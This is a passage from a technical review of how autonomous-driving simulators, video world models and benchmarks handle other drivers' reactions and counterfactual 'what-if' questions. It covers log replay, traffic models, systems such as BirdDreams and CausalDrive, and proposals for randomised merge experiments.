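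The weights, called a reward profile, describe what mattered to the driver at that moment. To estimate them, the program simulates other actions the driver could have taken. It gives each one a score of e^(−d), where d measures how far its outcome is from the real one, so an alternative with nearly the same result scores close to 1. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce these scores. For example, if the high-scoring alternatives all keep a long gap, the gap tends to get a large weight. The method assumes that the driver got roughly what they wanted.

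The program then plans twice for the second driver using the same weights, once for the recorded scene and once for a scene in which the first driver continues with their previous action instead of making decision C. If the two plans differ by more than a threshold, the program reports that C caused E. The program compares the plans with each other rather than with what the driver did, because no planner reproduces a human's choices exactly. The simulation no longer sets the second driver's decision by hand, so the arrow from C to that decision stays in place.

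In one test scene, a car joins a motorway from a ramp, and shortly before it changes lanes, a car in the target lane accelerates. Without this acceleration, according to the model, the merging driver would have slowed down first to avoid a collision. The reward profile gives weight to changing lanes and to avoiding a crash. Together, the profile and the link between the acceleration and the merge provide a readable explanation: the other car sped up, which let the merging driver change lanes safely without braking.

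On the 115 convoy scenes, this method had a precision of 0.827, a recall of 0.835 and an F1 of 0.749 in the thesis (0.768 in the conference paper). Its F1 was far higher than the fixed reward's 0.420 but lower than the collision test's 0.837. It did best when any difference between the two plans counted as a link. At higher thresholds it missed more links but was more precise than the collision test. Howard also shows two scenes with gradual speed changes in which it found a link that the collision test missed, but chose them because it did better there.

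Howard and colleagues credit the learnt weights for the improvement over the fixed reward. But the new method also lets the second driver choose again and uses a more detailed model of how cars move. Separating the effect of the weights from the effects of these other changes would require testing the new planner with fixed weights.

The reward profile can be misleading if it leaves out something the driver cared about. The regression then puts the weight on another measure that happened to fit, and the planner optimises for the wrong goal. In one junction scene, the method finds a link between two cars that probably did influence each other, so a benchmark that checks only for the link would have counted the result as correct. But in both simulated versions, a car veers off the road. The reward has no term for staying on the road, and the program has no rule for what a car does where a lane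 divides.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues at Edinburgh, presents CEMA, a system that explains a vehicle's decisions in ordinary language. According to Howard and colleagues, CEMA explains events from the point of view of one vehicle, and treats that vehicle's goals and the other road users as separate causes. Howard's models, by contrast, are meant to describe a scene from outside, as a crash investigator would.

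Much like the 2023 paper, the thesis does not use the discovered links for planning, which Howard names as its greatest limitation. The simulated planner also considers only one immediate action, which rules out manoeuvres with several stages, such as overtaking. The driving model does not represent uncertainty in its measurements. Howard suggests trying out learnt social norms on service robots first, because they could run small experiments on the people around them at little risk.

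*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of traffic simulation, similarly proposes combining learned traffic models with structured causal models of how drivers respond. It also suggests collecting data from controlled trials that use automated vehicles to test how people react.

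## World models that generate other road users' reactions

Howard's simulated cars are plain rectangles. That is enough for analysing a crash, but a policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that generates what its cameras would capture after each move. The simulator also has to include the response of the driver behind when the policy merges earlier than the recorded driver did. This response comes from the recording, a separate traffic model or, in several systems from 2026, the network that generates the video.

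### Log replay

In log replay, the policy controls the ego vehicle in a recorded drive while all other road users repeat their recorded paths. The surrounding traffic is realistic as long as the ego vehicle stays close to what the human driver did. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) gives the example of a car that, after a software update, changes lanes a second earlier than it used to. Real drivers would adapt, but the replayed ones keep to their recorded paths. If one of them drives into the ego vehicle, the simulator records a crash that a real driver might well have avoided. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, call this the ghost effect.

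Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. If the driver behind made room for a merging human driver, that driver makes room again in the replay, even for a policy that approaches too fast or fails to signal. This error is harder to notice because it produces a smooth merge instead of a crash.

More realistic images fix neither error. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests a planner inside a video world model in which the other road users follow their recorded paths. When the planner received real camera frames and the simulator's versions of them, its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its stop-or-go decision was the same on 99.0% of frames. The images are therefore good enough for the planner, but the other road users still do not react to it. Each simulation starts only 1.2 seconds before the event under test, so the ego vehicle has little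 time to depart from the recording beforehand.

### A separate traffic model

A traffic model receives the road layout and every road user's current position and speed, including the ego vehicle's, and calculates how the others move next. A renderer then turns the updated scene into camera images. In *BoschDreams-7V* (2026), the intelligent driver model updates the traffic ten times a second, and a video network generates the view from seven cameras. The policy can change its controls only every 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second covers 20 metres.

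*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) divides the work in the same way. A simulator, AlpaSim, tracks the scene's geometry and road users, and the video network draws the camera frames. The road users' reactions can be no more realistic than the method used to move them in the simulator, even if the video looks good.

In its standard form, the intelligent driver model sets a driver's acceleration from that driver's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed between the two. A simulated driver therefore brakes for a merging car only once that car counts as the vehicle ahead, and doesn't make room beforehand or speed up to close the gap. A learned traffic model can reproduce both behaviours, but developers then need to know how realistic it is.

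The best-known test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, first held in 2023. An entry receives about one second of recorded movement and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, including the ego vehicle's movement. The challenge uses these simulations to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour is under the entry's model. It scores features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and leaving the road separately, then combines the results into one realism score.

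This score tests reactions only indirectly. An entry whose drivers never brake for one another will produce too many collisions and lose points. But the score compares the simulations with recordings in which a human chose the ego vehicle's moves, so it has the weakness that Tang and colleagues found in accuracy scores for forecasts. It does not show how the simulated drivers would respond to a policy that forced its way in, and an entry could score highly even if its drivers yield too readily to a merge that no human would have attempted.

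### Leaving the reaction to the video network

A video world model of the third kind takes as input one or more camera images and a path for the ego vehicle. The input doesn't include the other road users' future paths, so the model has to generate their movements as it generates the video.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | A recorded scene and the policy's moves | A new ego path through the recorded traffic | Others ignore any departure from the recording |
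| Separate traffic model | Road layout, everyone's positions and speeds, and the policy's moves | New paths for everyone, which a renderer can draw | Others react only as the formula or learned model allows |
| Video world model | Camera images and an ego path | Video in which others may react | Vehicles can vanish, move impossibly or ignore the ego vehicle |

Yan and colleagues report that earlier models of this kind, such as Vista, often ignore the requested ego path as well. Errors also accumulate when a video model and a driving policy run in a loop. In *HelloWorld* (2026), a policy called Alpamayo 1.5 plans from the images that a video model generates. The video model then continues from its own earlier output and the new planned path, so the inputs to both networks drift further from recorded driving. To prepare the video model for this, *HelloWorld* also trains it on video it has generated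 itself.

### How BirdDreams works

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, November 2026), from NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST, tries to make generated vehicle movements more plausible. The paper argues that camera video is a poor source for learning how vehicles move, because vehicles hide one another and a shift of ten pixels means a much higher speed for a distant car than for a near one. BirdDreams therefore generates two videos at once, one from the front camera's view and one from directly above.

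The top-down view is a simple drawing of a square of road about 69 metres across, with the ego vehicle in the centre, facing upwards. Other vehicles are boxes, red at the front and blue at the back to show their direction. The image is 480 pixels on each side, and a pixel covers about 14 centimetres of road everywhere in the picture. For training, the researchers drew the top-down videos from the maps and object positions that came with the recordings. In use, the model needs only one camera image and draws the first top-down frame itself.

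Two diffusion networks with a total of about 4 billion parameters generate the videos. A diffusion network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. In every layer, each network can use the other's intermediate results. The top-down network contributes positions and headings, and the camera network contributes details missing from the top-down drawing, such as the state of a traffic light.

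The top-down view also tells the model where the ego vehicle should go. The program takes the latest top-down frame and shifts and rotates it to show how the scene would look from each later point on the ego path if nothing else moved. Let B_r be that latest frame, with the ego vehicle at position p_r and heading θ_r, and let pₜ and θₜ be its planned position and heading at time t. The shifted frame has this colour at pixel u:

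B̃ₜ(u) = B_r( Π[ R(θ_r)ᵀ ( R(θₜ) Π⁻¹(u) + pₜ − p_r ) ] )

Π⁻¹ converts a pixel to a position in metres relative to the ego vehicle, and Π converts a position back to a pixel. R is a rotation, and ᵀ reverses it. The formula calculates which point on the road the pixel will show at time t, finds that point in the old frame and copies its colour. If the ego vehicle is to drive 5 metres straight ahead, everything in the drawing moves down by about 35 pixels.

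The shifted frame is correct for a parked car, but a car driving alongside at the same speed drops back 5 metres in it when it should stay level. The model therefore uses the shifted frames only as a rough guide. During training, it receives them with a little noise added and learns to generate the real future, in which the other vehicles have moved. It generates the video in short chunks, and the last top-down frame of each chunk becomes the reference for the next. If a car behind brakes in one chunk, the next chunk starts from that car's new position.

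Training used about 670 hours of recorded driving and had two stages. In the first, the researchers mixed each chunk z with random noise ε to get (1 − σ)z + σε, and the networks learned to predict ε − z. The researchers chose the noise level σ separately for the two videos, so a nearly clean drawing was sometimes paired with a very noisy camera view, or the reverse. This trained each network to rely on the other when its own video was noisy. In the second stage, the model learned to continue from slightly faulty versions of the past video, as it does in use.

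Generating the video in chunks prevents most of the leakage of future information described earlier, because no chunk can use later ones. But each chunk receives the ego path for its whole length, and its frames can draw on one another, so a simulated driver could respond slightly before the ego vehicle moves. Hidden confounders are a more serious problem, because BirdDreams, like any forecaster trained on human merges, can overestimate how readily other drivers make room.

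### What BirdDreams measured and what it illustrated

The main measurements are of the ego vehicle's own movement. Seo and colleagues gave each model the path the recorded car took. A separate program then estimated the ego vehicle's path from the generated video and from the real one. The table gives the average distance in metres between the two estimated paths, on 200 clips from an NVIDIA dataset and 150 scenes from nuScenes.

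| Model | NVIDIA clips | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9.65 | 6.65 |
| UniFuture | 10.33 | 4.28 |
| GEM | 6.59 | 5.55 |
| DrivingDojo | 9.87 | 3.81 |
| OmniDreams, camera video only | 5.88 | 5.38 |
| BirdDreams | 3.83 | 3.42 |

BirdDreams had about 35% less error than the OmniDreams version on both sets, but only 10% less than DrivingDojo on nuScenes. Its error is about the width of a motorway lane. Some of this may come from the program that estimates the paths, and a car that is 3.5 metres behind schedule is still in the correct lane, but testing a close merge requires more precision. Without an ego path, the best of three BirdDreams videos per scene was 3.91 metres off on nuScenes, so supplying the path reduced the error by only half a metre.

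None of these figures measures reactions, because the ego vehicle followed its recorded path. The paper illustrates reactions with selected examples in which the ego vehicle does something else. In one, it cuts into a lane and the car behind slows down. In another, it drives on at a junction and a crossing car stops. The outcome can also depend on chance. With the same starting image and ego path, one run ended in a collision and another did not. These examples show that the model can generate a reaction, but not how often it does so or whether a real driver would have reacted the same way.

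The researchers also asked 25 people to compare BirdDreams with a version of OmniDreams that generated the other vehicles' movements from camera video alone. Both models started from the same images, followed the same altered ego paths and received a map of the road, which BirdDreams doesn't normally need. Each participant watched 15 pairs of videos, drawn at random from 119, and chose the one in which the surrounding vehicles moved and behaved more realistically. The researchers told participants that a crash is realistic if the ego vehicle's manoeuvre leaves no time to avoid it.

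In the 375 comparisons, participants preferred BirdDreams 57% of the time and OmniDreams 24% of the time, and rated the two about the same in the remaining 19%. When they preferred one video, they also marked what was wrong with the other:

| Problem | OmniDreams | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as a vehicle vanishing | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving, such as driving against traffic | 24% | 6% |
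| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

These are percentages of all 375 comparisons. Participants marked problems only in the video they rejected, so the percentages favour the model that won more often. Participants complained of a missing reaction in a third of the comparisons that OmniDreams lost (19 out of 57) and in nearly half of those that BirdDreams lost (11 out of 24). BirdDreams is clearly better at keeping vehicles solid and on the correct side of the road, but the evidence that it is better at reactions is weaker. When it lost, missing reactions were the most common of the three complaints.

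The participants also had no recording of the altered manoeuvre to compare with, since none exists. They judged whether the behaviour looked plausible, and a video in which every driver makes room can look plausible even if real drivers would have reacted differently.

### CausalDrive and the polite driver

CausalDrive, from the University of Macau and the carmaker Xiaomi, adds a text prompt that describes how people drive. The model receives one front-camera image, the ego path and the prompt. With the image and path unchanged, one prompt makes the other road users yield at a junction and another makes them rush through. The prompt applies to the whole scene and cannot direct a particular driver. The final network generates 12.4 frames per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for a person to drive in the simulation with a steering wheel. Vista generates about 0.3 frames per second.

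Yan and colleagues gave the models aggressive paths for the self-driving car, such as forced cut-ins, and counted how often the neighbouring vehicle slowed down as it should. It did so in 82.0% of cases with CausalDrive and 12.5% with Vista. Log replay scored 0% because replayed vehicles cannot react.

CausalDrive scored 82% with its prompt set to "Polite", an instruction Vista did not receive. The figure therefore shows that CausalDrive can generate yielding when prompted, which is useful for building test scenes, but it does not estimate how often real drivers would yield. The test also counts every failure to yield as a false collision, so a model that correctly reproduced stubborn drivers would score worse.

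The training data are also skewed towards yielding. Yan and colleagues collected 20,000 clips and used fixed rules to find interactions in them. A cut-in by the ego vehicle counts only if the car behind brakes at more than 1.5 m/s² or the time to collision suddenly drops. This rule can exclude cut-ins that the other driver ignored. Language models then wrote the descriptions that serve as prompts during training, and these summarise the interaction, including its outcome. A prompt can therefore contain part of what the model is supposed to predict.

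Two further results are weak evidence that the simulated reactions are right. A planner called UniAD scored 0.779 when driving in CausalDrive, against 0.690 and 0.728 in two other simulators. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of realism, but overly considerate simulated drivers would also raise a planner's score. They also trained a policy inside CausalDrive by trial and error and tested it on NAVSIM. The policy scored 90.7 overall, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, the planner it was based on, and both scored 94.7 for keeping a safe time to collision. NAVSIM is a non-reactive benchmark, so the overall improvement cannot show that the policy became better at interacting with other road users.

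### GAIA-4, the Waymo World Model and Apollo World

The British company Wayve released GAIA-4 in August 2026. Seo and colleagues describe a simulation that starts from a recorded scene and lets developers choose which road users react to the ego vehicle, while the rest of the scene follows the recording. This keeps most of the traffic real, but the ghost effect could still occur behind a reactive car. If that car brakes for the ego vehicle, a car behind it that is still following the recording may drive into it.

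Wayve's published evidence for its earlier models covers overall test results. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that results from tests in GAIA-3, the previous version, closely matched those from real-world driving. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models. This is encouraging, but most driving involves little negotiation, so a simulator could match the overall results and still get merges wrong.

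*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes Waymo's simulator, which adapts Google DeepMind's general video world model, Genie 3, to produce both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control a simulation through the ego vehicle's driving, written instructions, or a scene layout that includes other road users' behaviour. One intended use is to find out whether the car could safely have driven more confidently when it yielded. The answer depends almost entirely on what the other driver would have done, and Waymo does not explain whether the video model or the layout determines this.

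Waymo's evidence consists of demonstration videos, including one that continues a recorded drive along a different route. They show that the picture stays coherent when the car leaves its recorded path, where methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images tend to fail. None of the videos compares a simulated reaction with a real one. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* notes that the developers of Vista and Drive-WM likewise offer generated videos of unusual manoeuvres as evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

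Baidu presented its Apollo World simulator in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reports that the simulator's AI-driven cars and pedestrians react to the ego vehicle, and that it feeds simulated camera and lidar data back to the driving policy. Baidu trained the model on more than a billion frames and uses it to test its driverless taxis over complete trips. Each new version of the company's driving software needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average, which gives it a strong reason to want such a simulator. However, these figures are not evidence that the simulated pedestrians step back when real ones would.

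### Why recordings contain few bad manoeuvres

All the video models described here learn at least partly from recorded driving, and professional drivers rarely drive recklessly while being recorded. They also choose when to attempt a manoeuvre. In the earlier merge example, human drivers take 500 of every 1,000 opportunities to merge, and in all but 50 of those the other driver is already making room. A policy that merges every time would face a driver who is not already making room 500 times. The models therefore have the least data on the manoeuvres for which developers most need a simulator.

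Yan and colleagues call this gap "survival bias" and fill it with simulated driving. About 80% of their 20,000 clips are real, and the rest come from the CARLA simulator, which can stage collisions safely. They also follow *ReSim* (2025), an earlier video world model, in adding unsafe driving to the training data, because a model trained only on competent driving tends to handle sharp steering or an imminent crash badly.

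The extra data should help most with the ego vehicle's own motion, because the model trains on examples of reckless paths and is less likely to replace them with sensible ones. Scripted or random ego moves also avoid hidden confounders, as in BranchDrive. But the other drivers in CARLA follow programmed rules, which Yan and colleagues themselves criticise as too rigid to capture human behaviour. A model trained on this mixture may learn how people respond to ordinary driving and how CARLA's programmed drivers respond to dangerous driving. A developer can't tell from the generated video which of the two it shows.

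*RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing events with a general video model instead. The model takes a frame from a real drive and a description of an incident, including where it happens and which object is involved, and produces a ten-second clip. People then check each clip for distortions, mark the first frame of the incident and note whether the ego vehicle caused it. The resulting dataset, CounterDrive, contains 8,956 clips. Because the description specifies the incident in advance, a clip shows what a collision might look like but not how likely the other driver was to cause or avoid it. *RISE* uses the clips to train the parts of its system that predict the future and estimate risk, while the planner learns its paths from real drives.

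## Testing whether driving models answer what-if questions correctly

After a near miss, an investigator may want to know what would have happened if the car had braked a second earlier. A video world model will generate a plausible video if it is given the start of the recording and a path with earlier braking. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, by researchers at Purdue University and Bosch, argues that this doesn't answer the investigator's question, because the video shows what might follow early braking in any scene that starts this way. The investigator is asking about one particular episode, and the rest of the recording contains evidence about it that the model never received.

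### What might follow and what would have followed

In the researchers' example, a car approaches a junction, and a red car then pulls out of a side street. The red car would still have pulled out if the approaching car had accelerated. But a model that receives only the opening frames and the approaching car's new path leaves out the red car, because those frames don't show that it is about to pull out.

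Let H be the opening of the recording, F⁺ the rest of it, a′ the alternative action and Y the resulting video. Y with the subscript a′ is the video that a′ would have produced in this episode. The two predictions are:

Direct prediction: p(Y | H, a′)

Counterfactual prediction: p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

Now let w stand for everything about the scene that affects the outcome, including what the camera can't see. Both predictions average over the possible values of w, but they weight them differently:

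p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer w from the whole recording.
2. Action: replace the recorded action with a′.
3. Prediction: work out what follows from w and a′.

In the earlier merge example, abduction treats the human driver's decision to wait as evidence that the other driver was probably not making room. This is why the counterfactual probability of yielding was 0.455, compared with 0.675 for imposed merges in general.

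A planner deciding whether to merge has no F⁺ yet, so 0.675 is the right figure for it. The missing evidence matters when people use a world model to analyse past events, for instance to investigate an incident or decide who was liable.

### Three runs of the same simulated scene

To check a counterfactual prediction, researchers need an outcome that never happened. The Purdue and Bosch group therefore used the CARLA simulator, where they could run a scene again. They created 72 set-ups, in which another vehicle pulls out of a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. These gave 186 cases, and they recorded each case three times:

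- The ego vehicle follows its original path, and the event happens.
- The ego vehicle speeds up, slows down or stops, and the event happens as before. This is the true counterfactual outcome.
- The ego vehicle makes the same change, but the event never happens.

Each run lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are the shared history, and the model has to predict the last second.

The researchers score a prediction by comparing its frames with both altered runs. An image network called DINOv2 converts each frame into a list of numbers, and frames with similar content get similar numbers. Let Δ be a video's similarity to the true outcome minus its similarity to the run without the event. Then:

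recovered fraction = [Δ(prediction) − Δ(no event)] / [Δ(true outcome) − Δ(no event)]

A score of 0 means the event is completely missing from the prediction, and 1 means the prediction reproduces it. At 0.5, the prediction is equally similar to both runs.

The group tested two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, with and without evidence from the rest of the recording:

| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with evidence | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with evidence |
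|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All 186 cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The direct predictions mostly looked more like the run without the event. Nothing in the history shows that a car is about to leave the side street, and CARLA's computer-generated images differ from the ones these models trained on, so this result doesn't mean that the models are poor at predicting traffic.

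To supply the evidence, the researchers estimate how far away each recorded pixel is and redraw the scene from where the camera would have been. The world model then fills in what the recording doesn't show. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the redrawing, since pasting the redrawn pixels over the direct prediction alone gave scores of 0.68 and 0.67.

The recovered fraction also barely distinguishes the correct episode from a different one with a similar event. When the researchers supplied evidence from a different episode, the scores were 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the correct episode in the same test. A measure of local image differences did reveal the swap, because the distance from the true outcome more than doubled. A high recovered fraction therefore shows that the right kind of event appears, but the event could involve the wrong car in the wrong place.

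For merging, the benchmark's most important limit is that the other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so it does not test whether anyone would have reacted to the ego vehicle. The stated justification is that drivers need about a second to respond, and the test covers only one second. Over a longer period, the method would copy the recorded behaviour of people who would in fact have reacted, which is the same error as in log replay.

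### Traffic models facing a car that leaves the recording

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests reactions using traffic models that move vehicles on a map. The researchers took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, and gave the ego vehicle a new path in each, such as a different turn, a lane change or a different speed. A planner proposed the paths, and people checked that the other drivers could avoid a crash by reacting reasonably. When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic around the new paths, the ego vehicle collided at least once in 83% of scenes.

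They then let six learned traffic models control the other vehicles, without giving the models the ego vehicle's future path. All six caused fewer collisions than replay did, but models that are good at reproducing recordings lost most of their advantage. TrajTok, which won Waymo's simulation challenge in 2025, caused about 0.01 collisions per scene when it controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle followed its new path, the figure rose to 0.14. The older model MTR went from 0.08 to 0.15, almost level with TrajTok, although it still had more near misses.

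Some of this increase is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues chose the new paths because they cause conflicts, and a model that controls every vehicle can coordinate their movements. Even so, the results support the earlier objection that a realism score based on recordings is weak evidence of how well a model predicts reactions.

The benchmark scores collisions, traffic violations and impossible movements. It does not compare the simulated reactions with those of real people, who never encountered these paths. A traffic model in which everyone brakes early and gives way could therefore score very well. The evidence for *ReactDrive* (2026), a video world model, also lacks a comparison with real reactions. Viewers preferred how road users in its videos reacted to altered ego paths, and fewer of its frames showed a potential collision. But fewer potential collisions do not necessarily mean more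 realistic reactions, because some real drivers cause collisions by failing to yield.

### Asking a policy why it drives as it does

Some driving policies can answer questions in words. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and text, and produces both written reasoning and a path. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether such models answer causal questions correctly and whether their paths change accordingly. They wrote 7,285 questions about 815 moments from the nuScenes recordings. Each question concerns something visible in the scene, which they put in one of three groups:

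- Active: it affects what the ego vehicle is doing, like a green light that lets the car proceed. The eleven question types include which object is constraining the car, and whether the car would have behaved the same way had that object been in a different state.
- Dormant: it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. The three question types cover telling it apart from an active object, explaining why it has no effect, and identifying a change that would give it one.
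- Distractor: it is visible but irrelevant, like a van on the far side of the road. The four question types include whether the car would drive differently if it were removed.

A language model drafted the causal graph for each scene, and people corrected 46% of the drafts. An independent annotator later checked the answers to 365 questions and disagreed with three.

Of the yes/no questions, 1,000 also have a reference path. For example, a question might ask whether a car passing through a green light would still proceed if the light were red. The correct answer is "no", and the reference path shows the car stopping. A language model placed the points of each path one at a time, while a program checked them for collisions, lane position and feasible speeds. The tested model has to answer the question and produce a path for the altered scene. Its path error is the average distance in metres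 between its path and the reference path.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that understand images (the last three in the table). The path errors for altered scenes cover only forward-looking questions, such as what the car would do if the light turned red now. The last column covers all what-if paths, including those for questions about the past.

| Model | Correct answers | Path error, real scene (m) | Path error, altered scene (m) | What-if paths nearly unchanged |
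|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69% | 1.27 | 5.69 | 23% |
| OpenREAD | 64% | 3.97 | 4.34 | 43% |
| Orion | 57% | 8.10 | 7.88 | 99% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 55% | 0.68 | 2.90 | 42% |
| RecogDrive | 54% | 1.19 | 4.30 | 89% |
| SafeAuto | 49% | 5.43 | 4.53 | not reported |
| WiseAD | 39% | 2.91 | 1.97 | 17% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 37% | 1.31 | 2.70 | 34% |
| SimLingo | 34% | 4.65 | 5.07 | 80% |
| Omnidrive | 24% | 5.39 | 4.51 | 47% |
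| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 71% | 1.79 | 3.46 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 3.68 | 5.76 | 24% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 63% | 7.71 | 4.81 | 22% |

Random guessing would get 45.8% right, and four models did worse, possibly in part because the scoring program counted answers it could not read as wrong. Overall accuracy can also hide a tendency to favour one answer. Orion got 57% right overall, but it scored 0% on five types of multiple-choice question and 94% on questions where the model has to reject an irrelevant object as a cause, as one would expect from a model that tends to answer "no".

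Training a general-purpose model to drive seems to make its causal answers worse. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 34 percentage points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, which has the same underlying language model. For OpenREAD and Qwen3-VL-8B, another such pair, the gap was only 2 points. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training, but they compared only a few pairs.

Models that answered more questions correctly did not generally plan more accurate paths. WiseAD had the lowest path error in the altered scenes, although it answered fewer questions correctly than random guessing would. Chembu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.1 between answer accuracy and path error in the real scenes, which is close to zero. For the altered scenes, the averages in the table give a correlation of about +0.3, so the models with better answers tended to have slightly worse paths. Thirteen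 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The large share of unchanged paths is stronger evidence that answers and paths are disconnected, because these models drove almost the same way whatever the question told them to assume.

The exact path errors are less informative. A model that correctly brakes for the imagined red light still gets a large error if it brakes harder than in the reference path, and nobody knows how a human would have driven in that situation.

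CausalDriveBench also leaves out the ego vehicle's influence on other road users, which matters most in a merge. Its graphs contain arrows from other road users to the ego vehicle and between other road users, but none from the ego vehicle. One automatic rule reclassifies vehicles behind the ego vehicle as distractors because they rarely affect how it drives forward. The driver behind in the target lane, who has to make room, could therefore count as irrelevant. A model could answer every question correctly without being able to predict how other road users would respond to its own actions.

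### Changing a policy's internal forecast

A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it chooses a path. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with explanations that called for conflicting behaviour, and the path stayed the same. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the activations inside a policy trained by behavioural cloning, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, one of the traffic models in ReactSim-Bench.

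The study uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicts another vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead, and a second predicts the ego vehicle's position. Each outputs a square on an eight-by-eight grid, with squares 12.5 metres wide.

The researchers then changed the forecast for one vehicle and let the rest of the network run as usual. If g is the set of numbers that represents the vehicle in an early layer, the altered version is:

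g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σₛ wₛ

Here wₛ is the pattern that the probe associates with the chosen position at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. In some cases, Jeon and colleagues moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong forecast to see whether the plan would improve.

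| Model | Plan changed after a conflict was added | Plan changed after an error was corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

Because the researchers set the internal forecast themselves, this is an intervention in Pearl's sense and good evidence that the forecast influences the plan rather than merely accompanying it. The influence is uneven, however, as the cloned policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15.

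The exact rates may not be reliable, partly because the researchers chose suitable cases by hand from 100 scenes per model. They show the effect of random changes in a few examples but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often such changes would also have altered the plan. They also used a probe to read the new plan and did not let the policy drive it. The probe's squares are 12.5 metres wide, so it can miss a change of several metres.

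Two further tests suggest that the forecasts are often poor when they matter most. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles, the policies left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. As in Causal Agents, the policies were using irrelevant vehicles as cues.

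The experiment changes the policy's forecast of another vehicle and checks whether its plan changes. It doesn't show how real drivers behave, so a policy could adapt its plan perfectly to a forecast that everybody will yield and still cause a crash. In a merge, the policy also has to change its forecast of the other driver when its own plan changes, and the experiment doesn't test this.

### What a test of real reactions would need

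Ma and colleagues distinguish four levels of claim about a world model. For a merge, they would look like this:

| Level | Claim about the merge | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned prediction | This may happen if the car merges | Recordings of merges |
| Intervention-sensitive rollout | The other driver's response changes in this way with the car's action | Responses to merges that the car makes whether or not the other driver is making room |
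| Counterfactual comparison | Merging leads to this chain of responses and consequences, and waiting leads to that one | Responses to both actions in comparable situations |
| Causal identification | The data and the stated assumptions determine the effect of merging | A defence of the assumptions, such as that no common cause is missing |

The third level's name is confusing because Ma and colleagues use it for comparing actions the car could still take, which doesn't require abduction from a finished episode.

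A video model that accepts an ego path supports a claim at the first level. ReactSim-Bench partly supports a claim at the second, because it shows that simulated drivers respond to a new path, but it can't show that people would respond the same way. Khanzada and colleagues compare thirteen actions from nearly the same starting point, but their drivers are simulated too. Ma and colleagues conclude that claims about unchosen actions need explicit assumptions and limits and, where possible, support from interactive simulation, controlled or natural experiments, or learned models of how people respond.

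A controlled experiment could be small. In the earlier merge example, a model trained on human merges predicts that 89.5% of drivers will yield, but the true figure for imposed merges is 67.5%. If a test vehicle decided at random whether to merge, and merged 50 times, the model would predict that about 45 drivers would yield, but only about 34 would. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so 50 randomised merges could reveal an error that would not show up in millions of recorded ones. Testing the model across different speeds, gaps and cities would take many more merges.

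On a public road, the vehicle could choose at random only between safe options, such as merging now or two seconds later. The results would be weak evidence about tighter gaps. A driving simulator with human participants could cover those, though people may take more risks when a crash can't hurt them. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports that more researchers are now testing with human drivers, but criticises earlier work for limiting its systematic analysis to coarse outcomes, such as whether the driver yielded. A planner also needs data on when the driver started braking and how hard.

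Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only test predictions about merges in general. If the car waited in a particular episode, nobody can observe whether the other driver would have let it in. An investigator can only answer that question by assuming something about how the driver makes decisions, and two models that predict the randomised merges equally well can still give different answers.

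## Planning with a model of other drivers' reactions

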